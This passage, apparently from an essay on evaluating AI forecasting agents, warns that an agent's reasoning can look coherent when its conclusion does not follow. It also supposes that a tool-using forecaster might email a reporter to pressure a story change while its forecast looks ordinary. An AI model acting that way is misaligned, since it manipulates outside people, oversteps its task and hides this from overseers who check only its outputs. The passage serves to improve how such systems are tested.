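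Reading the model's explanations would not reliably replace these comparisons. Xu and colleagues warn that an AI agent's reasoning can look coherent even when its conclusion doesn't follow from the steps, and that this is especially hard to notice in forecasting because nobody knows the outcome yet.

A test that recorded only the stated probability could also miss other kinds of influence. Some forecasting systems read a question and return a number, but others take many steps and use outside tools. A system that could send email might pressure a reporter to change a story, as the gamblers did in the Israeli missile case, while giving a forecast that looked ordinary.
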